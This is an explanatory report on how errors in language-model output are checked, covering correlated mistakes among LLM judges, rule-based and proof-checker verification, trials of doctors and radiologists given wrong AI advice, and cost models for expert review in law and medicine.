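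The three judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, all small models that had been superseded by late 2026. They saw only the surrounding code and could not look anything up. A larger model might recognise more package names, but a newly published package and an invented one can look equally plausible. An ordinary program can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in the public registry, without using a language model.

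### When checkers share their mistakes

Organisations often try to make up for a weak checker by adding another. Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, and 20 per cent if they miss the same errors. They would miss 8 per cent with the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models.

The code study shows how a shared lack of evidence produces such failures. The judges accepted 93 per cent of the invented imports on average. Even if their mistakes had been otherwise unrelated, all three would have accepted about 80 per cent of the imports (0.93³), close to the actual figure. A fourth judge without access to the registry would probably have accepted most of them too.

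Even checkers of different designs sometimes share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, which choose among permitted answers and report a probability for each but write no text, with three fast, low-priced language models. The comparison used about 5,000 judgements that people had also made, on material ranging from chemistry answers to learners' essays. On the errors that a decision model called Jev made with the most confidence, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer. If the errors had been unrelated, about 50 per cent would have matched.

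Many organisations use a cheap checker first and send only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saved money but hardly improved accuracy. Even with the most favourable cut-off for doubt, the combination beat the best single checker by at most 2.7 percentage points. When they used each company's more expensive model as the second checker, the gain was at most 1.7 points, and the second checker mostly repeated the first one's mistakes.

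However, a language model can disagree with a human grader without being mistaken. Most of the tasks asked for a rating on a scale, and the models tended to give lower ratings than people did. They may have been applying a stricter convention, which would make them appear wrong on the same items. The 96 per cent is therefore better evidence that the models rate similarly than that they are all wrong.

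Forecasting figures need similar care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It suggests that similar training data and methods are partly responsible. But two forecasts of 50 per cent for the same event will always err in the same direction, too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't. So some of this correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

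Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and found that a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. These were open questions with many possible wrong answers, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch's judges had to choose from a short list, which makes it more likely that two models will pick the same wrong answer. A second model may therefore be useful for checking stated facts but poor at checking grades.

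Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They fed one model's answer into a second model and trained a small network to recognise errors from the second model's internal activity. Combined with a similar detector for the first model, this network raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in Llama 3.1 8B's science answers from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs access to both models' internal activity, which companies that sell closed models generally don't give customers.

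An organisation can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by testing both on a set of answers with errors that experts have confirmed, then counting the errors that both miss. If they miss mostly the same ones, a different source of evidence is likely to help more than a third model of the same kind.

### Rules that check a model's text

A program can check some parts of an answer exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* describes how Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built such checks into HAIMEDA, a system that helps a court-sworn expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The system is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit rules.

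The first check takes place before the language model writes anything. For the section describing the damage, the expert must supply either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the program does not let the model write the section, because the model would have to invent the missing details. Other rules depend on what the expert's notes say. For example, if they contain a safety-critical term, the program also requires a type of failure and a risk category.

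After the model has written a section, the program extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the source records. It accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 because both are the same date. But it flags the device number BF-1HTJO if the record has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero instead of the letter O at the end. A tired reader could easily miss that difference. Whole statements have no exact form to compare, so the program measures how similar they are to the source in wording and meaning. It also looks for facts in the record that the report has left out.

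Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times, using real reports into which they had inserted errors or from which they had removed information:

| What the program checks | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required facts, before writing | Logical rules | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
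| Whole statements | Similarity to the source | 72% | 65% |

The logical rules caught every missing fact because the builders had listed in advance what each section needs. They would not detect the absence of a fact that the builders had forgotten to list. The program compares dates and numbers exactly, but only those that its patterns recognise, and it missed 17 per cent of the invented ones. Statements are harder to check because a false one can closely resemble a true one. For example, changing "The pump failed before the fall" to "The pump failed after the fall" replaces only one word but could change who has to pay.

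The researchers also timed the expert on three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, writing took half as long and the final review took twice as long, for an overall saving of 30 per cent. Six reports by one person are too few for a reliable estimate. The system also used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, which may have left more errors to correct than a larger one would. Still, the result suggests that automatic checks can leave an expert with more reviewing to do, even when they save time overall.

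### Letting a model draft the rules

Another approach is to have the language model help build an expert system, which then answers the questions. Collecting knowledge from experts was the slowest part of building MYCIN, but a model can produce a first draft in minutes. Garrido-Merchán and Puente wrote a program that prompts a model for the concepts related to a topic and the relations between them. It turns the replies into facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, and adds the model's explanation of each relation as a comment. It then repeats this for every new concept. An expert can read, correct and run the file, and the finished system gives the same answer to the same query every time.

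A check of ten random facts from each of 25 topics against reference works found that 99.2 per cent were correct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 99.6 per cent with GPT-4.1. Both models were old by late 2026, but the topics were easy for them because the training text contains a great deal about subjects such as Plato, Kafka and the First World War. Drug interactions or the procedural rules of a small court would be a much harder test. The drafts also consisted mainly of single facts and simple relations, whereas MYCIN's rules combined several conditions and gave each conclusion a degree of certainty.

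Even when accuracy is high, a large draft takes a long time to check. Their program can produce about 25,000 facts on a topic in an hour, for roughly $10. At 99.2 per cent accuracy, about 200 of them would be wrong, and checking a sample of 250 can't show which. At one minute per fact, an expert would need more than 400 hours to check them all. That may be worthwhile if thousands of people will use the system, because each correction then applies to all of them, but it makes little sense for a single legal memo.

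### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, software can check an argument completely. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. It applies the same rules regardless of how the proof reads or whether a person or a model wrote it. By contrast, a model asked to check its own proof could repeat its original mistake.

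Lean checks the theorem as written. If a definition fails to capture the intended idea, the proof can be correct but prove something other than what the author meant. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, almost anything follows from them. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but this usually takes far less time than checking the proof by hand.

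In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reported that one paper described a new attack, while the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The proof checker Lean had verified that the proofs were correct.

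The main result was a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. The proofs did not settle whether this put anyone's messages at risk. That depends on whether the encryption standard protecting them relies on those problems, and on how much computation an attack would need at the key sizes people use.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), made that judgement in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue their move to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident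 in its standards.

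## How well experts catch a model's errors

Automatic checks miss some errors and flag many correct statements, so organisations usually have an expert read a model's output before anyone acts on it. This works only if people review the text effectively and consistently. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this "an assumption that does not always hold true". The best evidence comes from medicine, where several research teams have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and measured the effect on their diagnoses.

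### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a doctor might prescribe the drug a model suggests even though the patient's record lists an allergy to it. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning.

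Radiologists miss abnormalities when software wrongly marks a scan as clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the typical reader detected 71 per cent of breast cancers, but only 39 per cent of those the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less closely.

A doctor can follow a wrong recommendation without being biased. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the model will be right on 19 of those. If the doctor has no other evidence, it is reasonable to follow the model every time, even though it will be wrong on the other four. This trust becomes automation bias when the doctor ignores or doesn't check available evidence that should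 outweigh the model's record, such as a contradictory laboratory result.

Some doctors who repeat a model's mistake would have made it without the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. A diagnostic assistant ran during all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8 per cent of the time if they did not.

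Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 points may be due to the assistant, but they could also be due to chance. The odds of agreement were 2.08 times as high when the suggestion was visible, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.89 to 5.19. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

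Overall, the assistant helped. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). They could not use any other reference, so the unaided figure may be lower than it would be in a real clinic. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

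In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan to test whether training protects doctors from a language model's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice, and the other half advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors could ignore the advice or use their usual references alongside it. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

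Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given advice that was wrong in half of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Since only half of the second group's cases came with wrong advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or nearly 30 points in the overall score.

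That is a large effect for doctors who had just taken a course on the subject. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice. Because right advice helps, a doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely might also have scored below 84.9 per cent. The trial therefore can't show that the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course had helped.

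An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without a model. The 58 doctors who finished it had also taken AI training. Those who had only conventional references averaged 42.6 per cent, while those who could also use a model averaged 71.4 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Even the doctors with half-wrong advice in the later trial scored far above 42.6 per cent. The two trials tested different doctors, so this only weakly suggests that unreliable advice may be better than none.

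Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this study, 72 trained doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

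The cues helped, though the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to substantial, and the trial doesn't show how much of it came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the lights. The trial may also overstate how well the lights work, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make it too, and a wrong answer could then get a green light.

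### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

Experience offers some protection against a model's errors, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

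| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still got more than half of these images wrong.

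Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate. Adjacent BI-RADS categories can be difficult to tell apart, and a radiologist can reasonably give some weight to a second opinion in a borderline case. The drop therefore includes some mistakes that the suggestions did not cause.

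People prone to automation bias can still do better with a tool than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (interval 1.09 to 1.51). The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 per cent in both groups, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI. The software analysed images and was not a language model, but the trial measured the combined effect of good and bad suggestions at the rates at which they occur in practice, which is what matters to a screening programme.

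### Whether an explanation exposes the error

A model's written reasoning might help an expert notice a mistake. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without a model. The others received GPT-4's advice, including any errors, in one of three formats.

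| Format of the advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no advice (interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25 to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63 to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

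Where the last column gives a range, the figure depends on whether the explanation attached to the wrong diagnosis was correct. For the ranked list, the column counts only agreement with the first diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis less often when it came with reasoning than when it came in a ranked list, but they followed it about as rarely when it came alone. The ranked list may have made them less likely to consider diagnoses that were not on it. Only four to seven of the 20 diagnoses were wrong in each format, and the wrong cases were not all the same, so differences between cases could also explain part of the result.

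The step-by-step group also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But the format made no significant difference on the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The radiologists don't seem to have judged the advice mainly by its reasoning, since those in the step-by-step group accepted correct diagnoses 94.0 per cent of the time when the explanation contained an error and 90.8 per cent when it did not.

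### Evidence from hospital clinics

Doctors may behave differently in an experiment than with real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a trial at two Chinese hospitals with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed the patient for three or four minutes and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter in the group with the chatbot alone than in the group without it.

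To check whether the specialists were copying the reports, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a combined measure of how many items a classifier finds and how many of its picks are right) of 0.57. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

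This suggests that the specialists were not copying wholesale, but it is little evidence of how well they caught errors. Nobody planted any errors, and accepting an occasional wrong diagnosis would hardly change the overall style of a specialist's notes. When the researchers compared reports with notes directly, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7 per cent of cases. They disagreed outright in only 2.8 to 5.7 per cent, depending on the part of the note, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left that part blank. One would expect such agreement if the chatbot was usually right, but also if the specialists usually deferred to it.

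### When review makes the answers worse

It seems obvious that adding a human check to a model must raise accuracy, but a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model errs at rate p. A reviewer corrects a share d of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the right answers. The error rate after review is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

where the first part is the errors that remain and the second is the errors that the reviewer has introduced. Review improves accuracy only if

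p × d > (1 − p) × f

If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of its errors but overturns 3 per cent of its right answers, the review raises the error rate to 5.85 per cent. Among 2,000 answers, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 57 of the 1,900 right ones, which leaves 117 wrong.

The same reviewer would be useful with a weaker model:

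| Model's error rate | Wrong answers in 2,000 | Corrected | Right answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 160 | 48 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 200 | 80 | 54 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 57 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 20 | 8 | about 59 | 3.6% |

This reviewer breaks even when the model is wrong about 7 per cent of the time. In general, review reduces errors only if d is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as f. That threshold is 4 times at an error rate of 20 per cent, 19 times at 5 per cent and 99 times at 1 per cent. As a model improves, a reviewer has to be much more careful about overturning its answers, even before counting the cost of the review.

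d and f also change with the model. Someone who knows that a model is nearly always right may overturn fewer answers, which would lower f and probably d. The inequality can't predict what a particular reviewer will do, but an organisation can estimate all three numbers by having its reviewers check answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

### Doctors with a model against the model alone

Researchers found early on that a model could score higher alone than doctors who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American physicians at the end of 2023. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with conventional references alone, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. However, the researchers had carefully developed its prompt, while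 the physicians had no training in writing prompts, and its score came from only three runs of the same six cases.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later trials have mostly found that doctors do benefit from a model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two workflows for doctors and AI to work together. These raised accuracy from 75 per cent to 82 and 85 per cent, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). In the nephrology trial itself, 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, evaluated difficult kidney cases, and GPT-5's suggestions raised the share with a correct diagnosis in the top three from 37.2 to 57.5 per cent. In all of these trials, the model alone still scored highest.

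| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi's earlier trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with the model |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Scoring differs between trials, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

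Clinicians in the kidney trial lost accuracy mainly by not adopting GPT-5's correct suggestions. Those in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. In 178 evaluations the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the clinician corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Automation bias was rare by comparison. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Committing to an answer beforehand may have made the clinicians less willing to change it, whether it was right or wrong.

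If these clinicians are treated as reviewers of GPT-5, they overturned far too many right answers. They left 93 right suggestions unused (178 − 85), out of at most 247 that they could have seen (178 + 69), so f, the share of right answers overturned, was at least 38 per cent. GPT-5 was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, so with f that high, reviewers who corrected all its errors would still have been less accurate than GPT-5 alone.

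In a *JAMA* essay described by Medical Economics, doctors argue from such results that where AI is consistently better than people working alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. The trials in the table fit that claim, but the evidence that models consistently outperform doctors is weaker. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of clinical studies in which language models beat the human comparison group in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons. The models did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

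### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

Measuring a reviewer's mistakes requires reliable answers to check against, and experts make errors in those answers too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. One problem requires adapting equations from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solving them numerically.

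OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. At first the researchers thought it had made several more errors. When they reviewed those cases with the specialists who had supplied them, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these mistakes, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in each case.

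A reviewer who had trusted the original solutions would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The 50 answers contained only one error, so a reviewer who corrected it but spoiled two right answers would have left the set worse. The researchers found the mistakes in the original solutions because they treated a disagreement as a reason to check both solutions. This method would have missed any mistake shared by the specialist and the model, because it would have caused no disagreement.

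The remaining errors of strong models may also be harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues report that some mistakes by weaker models would have been obvious to an expert. Two of those models used the five-dimensional formulas from the paper without adapting them. Errors by Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, were subtle. In one case, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of those given in the problem. If this pattern is general, a better model lowers both p and d, and each reduction makes review less useful.

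These calculations had answers that anyone can compare, and they were not meant to represent all of physics. Chandra and colleagues still consider human experts necessary for the earlier work of choosing a worthwhile problem and turning it into a calculation.

### What case descriptions and averages leave out

Defenders of human review reply that written cases remove much of what doctors contribute. Goh and colleagues make this point about their own trial, which did not test interviewing a patient or collecting information because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case, as in the test of MYCIN. A doctor seeing a patient in person may notice that the patient is short of breath after crossing the room, or learn that the patient stopped taking a drug weeks ago, but the model can't use these facts unless someone enters them.

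This is a strong objection to replacing doctors on the basis of written cases. It is a weaker defence of review in general, because a reviewer who reads only the same summary as the model has no such advantage. The objection also weakens somewhat as models begin to collect information themselves. In Cusacovich and colleagues' consultations, doctors had to question a simulated patient, and the assistant still improved their diagnoses. Tao and colleagues' chatbot interviewed real patients. Neither study compared a model working alone with a doctor who had met the same patient, a comparison that would settle the question.

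Average accuracy also counts every error equally, so missing a heart attack lowers it as much as naming the wrong harmless virus. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans each year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. A reviewer who reliably catches mistakes about those conditions could be worth having even if the overall error rate rises.

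The inequality can take this into account. If H is the average harm of the errors that a reviewer corrects and h is the average harm of the errors that the reviewer introduces, review reduces total harm when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × h

In the example of 2,000 answers, the reviewer corrected 40 errors and introduced 57. Review would still reduce harm if the corrected errors were on average more than 1.43 times (57/40) as harmful as the new ones. A reviewer who concentrates on dangerous mistakes and leaves trivial ones alone could meet that condition without much difficulty.

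But reviewers don't necessarily catch the worst errors. The trials of doctors described here scored diagnoses and reasoning, not potential harm to patients, and with six to 20 cases per doctor, they were unlikely to include a rare disaster. The NOHARM study did rate harm, and most of the severe errors it found were omissions, which reviewers easily miss.

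## How much to check

Reviewing a model's output takes expert time, and saving expert time is a main reason for using a model. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that for lawyers the two often cancel out. He restates the argument for general readers in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models do not grasp whether a statement is true, and nobody can see how they reach an answer, so a lawyer can't tell in advance which outputs will be wrong.
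2. Lawyers owe honesty and accuracy to courts and clients, so they must "exhaustively verify" whatever a model produces.
3. The more a lawyer relies on a model, the more a mistake can cost and the more checking the output needs.
4. The time saved in drafting therefore goes into checking, and the net value of the model is often negligible.

Yuvaraj offers this as a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that he has no timings to support it. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an illustration instead, in which a model does ten hours of legal research and returns 25 citations. Checking that each case exists and supports its point could take eight hours or more, which assumes about 19 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, the check would take about two hours and the model would be well worth using.

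### Testing the premises

Models' errors are partly predictable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that legal hallucination is a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. A lawyer who knows that models are weakest on rare details can check those first, but still doesn't know how often a particular tool fails at a particular task. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that New York's court rules and bar guidelines call for such error rates, which nobody has measured in a way that allows comparison.

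The second premise overstates the duty to check. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and less checking is needed when earlier experience with the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. New York has a stricter model rule on invented material, in effect since June 2026, which judges may adopt. It requires anyone who files a document to "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases. So Yuvaraj is right about checking that cited cases exist, at least where a judge has adopted the rule. Otherwise lawyers have some discretion, although Williams argues that without error rates they have no sound basis for using it.

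Slaw also points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. If so, only the checking beyond that counts as added work from using a model. A lawyer replies in the comments that this can be a lot of work, because it may take a long time to establish that an invented case does not exist.

The paradox depends most on whether checking takes as much effort as doing the work. It may for omissions. Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research. But lawyers who work without a model don't normally research every question twice, so a full search for omissions would hold the model's work to a higher standard than their own. For other errors, the effort varies too much for a general rule. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that checking time can't be inferred from the length of an output, because that time depends on the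 novelty of the work, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the consequences of an error.

### A simple cost model

The time a task takes with a model has three parts:

time with the model = generation + checking + (1 − a) × time without the model

Here a is the share of drafts good enough to use, and the last term assumes that the expert redoes the rest from scratch. The model saves time if a is greater than (generation time + checking time) ÷ time without the model.

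In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts took 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work. The researchers counted a draft as usable if an expert preferred it to the human version. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical better model.

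| Model | Usable drafts | Generation (minutes) | Checking | Expected redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 404 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 | 109 | 354 | 464 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4.5 | 109 | 246 | 360 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 4.5 | 109 | 81 | 194 |

Using GPT-4o added an hour per task, while using GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes. A model saves time only if more than 28 per cent of its drafts are usable. Checking a draft took 27 per cent as long as doing the work, so on average checking alone did not use up the time saved in drafting. With GPT-5, most of the time went into redoing rejected drafts.

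The formula probably understates the saving because it assumes that experts redo every losing draft from scratch. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar", and few people would start those again. Lijo (2026) drops that assumption in *Counting the Bandages* and puts the speed-up from GPT-5 between 1.12 and 3.56 times. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but a better model could not exceed the upper figure if it generated drafts as slowly and an expert still spent 109 minutes on each one. The formula also leaves out the harm from errors that the expert misses. Patwardhan and colleagues report that about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

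### Measured times

In Los Angeles, court staff review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, most of them against people who never responded. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that suggests whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting lines in the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

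Students with the assistant spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement, a saving of 12.8 seconds, or about a minute and a half over the seven requirements in a case. Their accuracy also rose by 5.3 percentage points. The time saving was 34 per cent for the date of the last payment, which a student working alone has to find in a file of about 55 pages, while a student with the assistant can confirm it by reading one highlighted line. Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some, making errors they would probably have avoided alone. The gain may differ in a real court, where attorneys have more experience and spend only about four minutes on a case.

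In *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), checking took longer than the original work. Law students and a paralegal needed two to three hours to research and answer eight questions about Canadian case law, or 15 to 23 minutes per question. The researchers expected judging the relevance of documents found by AI search to be quicker, but it took over an hour per question. The experts were judging the results of three search methods, and a lawyer would use only one. A third of the time is still more than 20 minutes, about as long as answering the question unaided. This was not a controlled experiment, so it shows only that checking can take as long as doing the work when each result is a long court decision.

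Other professionals have also had mixed results. Lijo reanalyses a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools. The developers misjudged how the tools affected their speed by about 40 percentage points, so surveys of time saved are weak evidence.

Speed can also hide a loss of quality. In another study he reworks, consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0 per cent got the right answer, compared with 84.5 per cent of those without GPT-4. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers. Using the model therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

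### When one more check is worthwhile

Checking one more output is worthwhile if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Catching an error avoids a loss equal to the harm the error would have done, minus the cost of repairing it. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's letters to clients contain a wrong appeal deadline, that a check catches 90 per cent of these, and that catching each one avoids a loss of $20,000. The check is worth up to $360 per letter (0.02 × 0.9 × 20,000). If a wrong meeting time occurs as often and costs $50, the same check is worth up to 90 cents. In both cases, the check is worth less if the reviewer sometimes makes right answers wrong.

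The rule can also be used to decide how long to keep checking. Lijo models a check as a search in which an error, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average. A missed error takes up 600 minutes later, while repairing one when it is found takes 10. The longer the checker searches without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains. The checker should stop when that chance falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. That takes about 12 minutes for a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and less than one minute for a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

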